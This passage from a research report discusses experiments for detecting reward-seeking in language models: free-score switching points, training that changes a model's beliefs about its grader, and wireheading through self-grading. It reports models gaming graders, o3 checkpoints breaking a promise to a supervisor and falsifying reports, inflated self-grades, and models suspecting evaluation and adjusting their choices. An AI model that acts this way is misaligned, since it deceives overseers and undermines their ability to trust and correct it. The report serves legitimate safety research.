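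Declaring the points worthless is the best test of whether a model compares numbers for their own sake, since only such a model would keep the same switching point. It also reveals a dislike of work, because the model no longer gets anything for its effort. But it doesn't separate reward-seeking from obedience. With no points at stake, a reward-seeking model looks for other clues about what a grader would like and will often conclude that it should do the task, as an obedient model would. The user's plea is more useful for telling these two apart, because it gives the obedient model a strong reason to work without changing the points.

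Multiplying the scores by ten does little to distinguish the possible explanations for a switching point. If the model would give up a fixed 9 points to avoid the conversions, its switching point should rise to about 730, which is 9 less than the 740 points it would accept in place of the equivalent lottery. But the amount it would give up to avoid effort may grow with the payment, as it did for the people Westbrook and colleagues tested, and then this model would also switch near 650.

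Real results will probably be mixed. Suppose the invented model switches at 62 when the points are worthless and at 88 when the user needs the list. If each estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, the fall from 65 to 62 could be chance, but the rise from 65 to 88 is about eight times its standard error. The model would then seem to combine arithmetic with concern for the user's wishes, and there would be little reason to suspect reward-seeking. Each changed prompt also needs to be tested in several wordings, as in the stability test, because a single paraphrase moved the invented model's switching point by up to 8 points.

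### Why the prompt alone may not be enough

A reward-seeker may care about its score from the real grader rather than the points in the prompt. If it suspects that the real grader is checking whether it does honest work, it will turn down the free score and look like a model that values the task.

Højmark and colleagues show examples of this problem from tests that stated a grader's preference in the prompt. One model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. Another called the stated preference a trap. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. These examples show that the same motive can lead to either choice, but not how common such reasoning is, because the researchers picked them by hand.

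Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly. On tests for reward-seeking, two checkpoints of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written mention of the grader.

The word "points" may also matter. In a transcript that OpenAI published, a model wrote about maximising the "final reward" of the conversation and wanting to pass, and used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. Such a model might well treat free points as reward. But o3 ignored a hint in the toy experiment when the field was called something like "cost", so an experimenter should try several labels before concluding that a model has no drive for scores.

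### Preferences that do not change the work

If a model had a drive for scores, we might expect it to work harder when more is at stake. But the evidence so far suggests that a model's choices may not match how hard it works.

The seven models that Zhou and Ackerman tested wrote no better for prizes they ranked high than for prizes they ranked low, even though their rankings were very coherent. The rankings covered four areas: saving the lives of followers of different religions, saving animals of different species, saving people of different nationalities, and enacting different policies. The rankings predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fit with 94.4% accuracy on average and 88.9% in the worst case.

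The writing tasks were essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three judge models compared 8,400 pairs of texts. The 95% interval for the share of wins by texts written for the preferred outcome was 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect on quality is small.

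A null result like this could mean that the judges can't tell good writing from bad, or that the models always write equally well. Zhou and Ackerman tested these explanations by changing other parts of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model prefers | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
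| Harmful outcome if the entry wins | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The plea for effort made a clear difference in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement. Harmful outcomes made the writing worse, so what would happen if the models won did affect their writing. But the difference between outcomes that a model ranked high and low did not matter.

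Belotti and colleagues' experiment with eight tasks used by economists supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker evidence. In a two-by-two design, they varied whether a model was promised money for each correct answer and whether it was told to behave like a human participant. Neither instruction significantly changed accuracy across the 23 models. But most of the tasks were either easy for the models or beyond many of them. They also set reasoning effort to high where they could and capped each answer, including the reasoning, at 2,048 tokens, which left the models few ways to try harder for the money.

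These two studies are much weaker evidence about choices between options. In both, the model had to do the work whatever the prize, so the prize could affect only how well it did the work. A free score lets the model decide whether to do the work at all, which is closer to the choices that Zhou and Ackerman predicted well. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier experiments in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The partial-credit result in the Python experiment fits this pattern, since a new scoring rule changed what the model tried to do.

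A model could have a stable switching point and still work no harder for 1,000 points than for 10. The studies show that a coherent set of choices is not enough to infer that a model has a motive that affects its behavior in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman's models had coherent preferences by any ordinary test, but nothing the researchers measured in the models' writing reflected those preferences.

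The experimenter can check for the same gap by removing the free score, offering 10, 100 or 1,000 points for converting 40 numbers, and measuring accuracy. The invented model succeeds 80% of the time, which leaves room for improvement. With 400 runs at each task score, a difference in accuracy of about 6 percentage points between two scores would be statistically clear. If accuracy rose with the number of points offered, that would be good evidence that points motivate the model, particularly if the effect disappeared when the points were worthless. A flat result would be harder to interpret, because a model that seeks reward might already be doing its best.

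### When the larger number wins

Coins can also change what a model chooses even when they have no use. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung let three Claude models from 2025 explore four virtual rooms, each with 20 letters to read and answer. One room held letters on topics the model had said it liked. The other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. Each model had ten sessions without coins, ten in which entering a room cost coins, and ten in which it earned them. In the earning sessions, the favourite room paid 2 coins, the coding and repetitive rooms 10 each, and the criticism room 20.

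Without coins, Claude Sonnet 4 read an average of 9.8 letters in its favourite room and 2.3 in the room of criticism. When the rooms gave coins, it read 2.5 and 4.6. Claude Opus 4 shifted less in the same direction, from 4.6 and 2.0 to 3.6 and 3.3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference between rooms when there were no coins. With coins, it read 2.3 letters in its favourite room and 5.8 in the room of criticism. It then kept walking in and out of the room that gave the most coins, even when it seemed to believe there were no letters left, and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

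Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never told the models what the coins were for, what they were worth or how many counted as a lot. Sonnet 3.7's behaviour therefore looks more like following a rule of going wherever the number is largest than like weighing coins against pleasant reading. Or the model may have taken the coins as a sign that the game's designers wanted it to collect them, and done so out of obedience.

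Charging for entry had less effect, at least on Opus 4. It read 6.0 letters in its favourite room, which cost 20 coins, and 4.0 in the room of criticism, which cost 2. This is weak evidence that its preferences outweighed the coins, because the price was low. The model started these sessions with 200 coins, and one payment let it read every letter in a room. A model that understood this could satisfy its preference for a tenth of its money, although both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often did the arithmetic badly.

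In a free-score experiment, a model that always picks the larger number would look diligent. Offered 100 points for the task or 95 free points, it does the task, whatever its chance of success. It switches at 100 free points whether the list has 10, 40 or 160 numbers. An experimenter who used only the shortest list could easily mistake it for the invented task-valuer, which switches at 105 on that list. The longest list separates them, because the task-valuer's switching point falls to 60.

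### Changing what the model believes about its grader

An experimenter could check switching points against an independent measure of reward-seeking. The most developed such measure is the method of Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, which changes a model's beliefs through training instead of stating them in a prompt.

The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and internal memos, that describe a grader's preferences as established fact, and then train the model on these documents. The documents never show a model acting on the preferences, because otherwise the model being trained might just copy the behaviour.

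In early trials, models that learned what one authority wanted tended to infer that other authorities wanted it too. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style might then adopt it to please the user. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model on opposite conflicts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a style and users prefer the alternative. In the other's, the preferences are swapped. The grader gap is the difference between the two copies' behaviour, and it is positive if the model sides with the grader.

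They applied this to four checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another in pairs over three harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew during training for every pair that included the grader and changed comparatively little for the others. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. A general tendency to believe new documents more readily can't easily explain why the growth was specific to the grader.

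The largest effects came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap | Gap in log-odds |
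|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Log-odds are useful because a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move. After learning that the grader rewarded completion, the late checkpoint broke promises about as often as it had before the new training. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty caused nearly all of the change. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to avoid bad consequences.

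Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one style, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points for the retrained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 for the retrained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original.

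This is fairly strong evidence that the grader gap tracks something real. It doesn't show whether a model values a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its parameters, and a switching point can't show that either.

An experimenter could also combine the two methods by training two copies of a model on opposite claims. The first would learn that graders reward taking free scores while users want the task done, and the second would learn the reverse. Both copies would then see the same offers. If the first switched at 50 points and the second at 85, their choices would depend on their beliefs about the grader, even though the prompt never mentioned one. If the model followed users instead, the first copy would switch at a higher score than the second. Because the experiment requires training the model, outsiders could run it only with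 open models or a developer's help.

### The failed replication on Olmo 3

The finding that the grader gap grows during a developer's own training run comes from o3 alone. In December 2026, the blogger vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that an attempt to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, did not reproduce the finding. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is outcome-reward training in which the grader can check answers automatically. Olmo 3 suits this comparison because, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the release covers the whole course of the model's development and not just the finished version.

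The obvious explanation for the Olmo 3 result is that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Olmo 3 and o3 came from different developers, who used different data and grading, so there is no reason to expect identical results. The other explanation is that the method failed to detect reward-seeking in Olmo 3. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable measurements, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the set-up was poor. The Olmo 3 result doesn't undermine the measurements on o3, but it is a good reason not to assume that they apply to models in general.

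A free-score experiment on the same Olmo checkpoints could help decide between these readings, since it doesn't depend on the model absorbing false beliefs. If the points affected the model's choices the same way before and after training, both methods would have found no change, and a poor set-up would be a less likely explanation.

### Comparing checkpoints

Comparing one model before and after outcome-reward training avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between models. But the training also makes the model better at its tasks, and that alone moves the switching point. The table shows an invented example, in which the later version is the invented model used elsewhere in this report.

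| Measurement (invented example, 40 numbers) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 80% |
| Score-maximising threshold | 60 | 80 |
| Switching point for the matched lottery | 50 | 74 |
| Switching point for the task | 44 | 65 |
| Switching point when the user says the task matters | 84 | 70 |
| Choice when the points are worthless | Task at every offer | Task at every offer |

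The task's switching point rises by 21 points, but this is not evidence about motive, because the lottery's switching point rises by 24 points only because the model now succeeds more often. The gap due to work grows from 6 to 9 points, an increase about the size of the measurement error.

The user's plea raises the switching point by 40 points before training, but by only 5 afterwards. The trained model still stops responding to the points when they are worthless, so it isn't just comparing numbers. Points that count seem to affect its choice, and what the user says seems to affect it less than before. Of the four explanations, reward-seeking fits this best. The case for it would be considerably stronger if the same checkpoints also showed a growing grader gap.

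Such a comparison needs checkpoints that differ only in the outcome-reward training. A finished product has usually also had safety training. In the toy experiment, safety training lowered o3's gaming rate, but the result doesn't show whether the interest in reward had gone. If the grader also penalised long answers, the gap due to work could widen.

A model's switching point could also rise simply because it suspects a test and turns down free points to look hard-working. Such suspicion can vary between checkpoints. Two versions of Olmo's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model differ only in that the later one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, but it stated about twice as often that it might be under evaluation, according to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*. The experimenter should count how often each checkpoint mentions being tested and compare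 the switching points in runs with and without such remarks, although this will miss suspicions the model doesn't write down.

### A positive control

If the switching points show no sign of reward-seeking, the experimenter needs to know whether the test could have detected it. The experimenter can check this by running the test on a positive control, a model that should give a positive result because its training rewarded the pursuit of scores.

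*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) describes one way to make such a model. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on summarising news, simple arithmetic and classifying film reviews. After each answer, the model graded its own work from 0 to 1. In one condition, that grade was the reward. In a comparison condition, the model also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality.

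A model that gives itself a grade of 1 is like one that accepts a free score equal to the full task score. If it grades itself honestly, its reward equals its real accuracy. When that accuracy is 0.2, a false grade of 1 earns 0.8 more. Africa and Ting prove that the false grade is the better choice for a model that maximises this reward, as long as honest work earns less than 1.

The models learned to inflate their self-grades when those grades determined the reward. On summaries, these self-grades exceeded real quality by about 0.92. But self-grades also exceeded real quality by about 0.55 in the comparison condition, where inflating them gained nothing. Only the difference of about 0.37 is due to the link between grade and reward, so an experimenter without the comparison condition would have greatly overestimated how much that link increased the inflation.

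In the free-score test, the experimenter would give both models the same offers and the same plea from the user. If the self-graded model had learned to pursue scores in general, the plea should move its switching point less than it moves the comparison model's. But the self-graded model may have learned only the habit of writing a high number when asked for a grade. In that case, the two models might respond identically to free scores even if the test worked perfectly.

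Low ability is also a problem. Llama's quality score on summaries stayed at about 0.05 when its own grades determined the reward, so it would earn about 5 points on average from an equivalent task worth 100. Accepting almost any free score would therefore earn it more, whatever its motives. Mistral would be a better subject on arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got about 75% of answers right. However, Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral 7B model were both position-locked in Kireyev's hotel test, so the experimenter would probably have to repeat the training on a larger model.

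Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b may be the best control available. It is much larger, it learned to cheat through outcome-reward training, and its grader gap is far higher than the unmodified model's. If the plea moved the switching points of both versions equally, the free-score test would have missed a difference that the contrastive method detected easily. A negative result on any other model would then be weak evidence.
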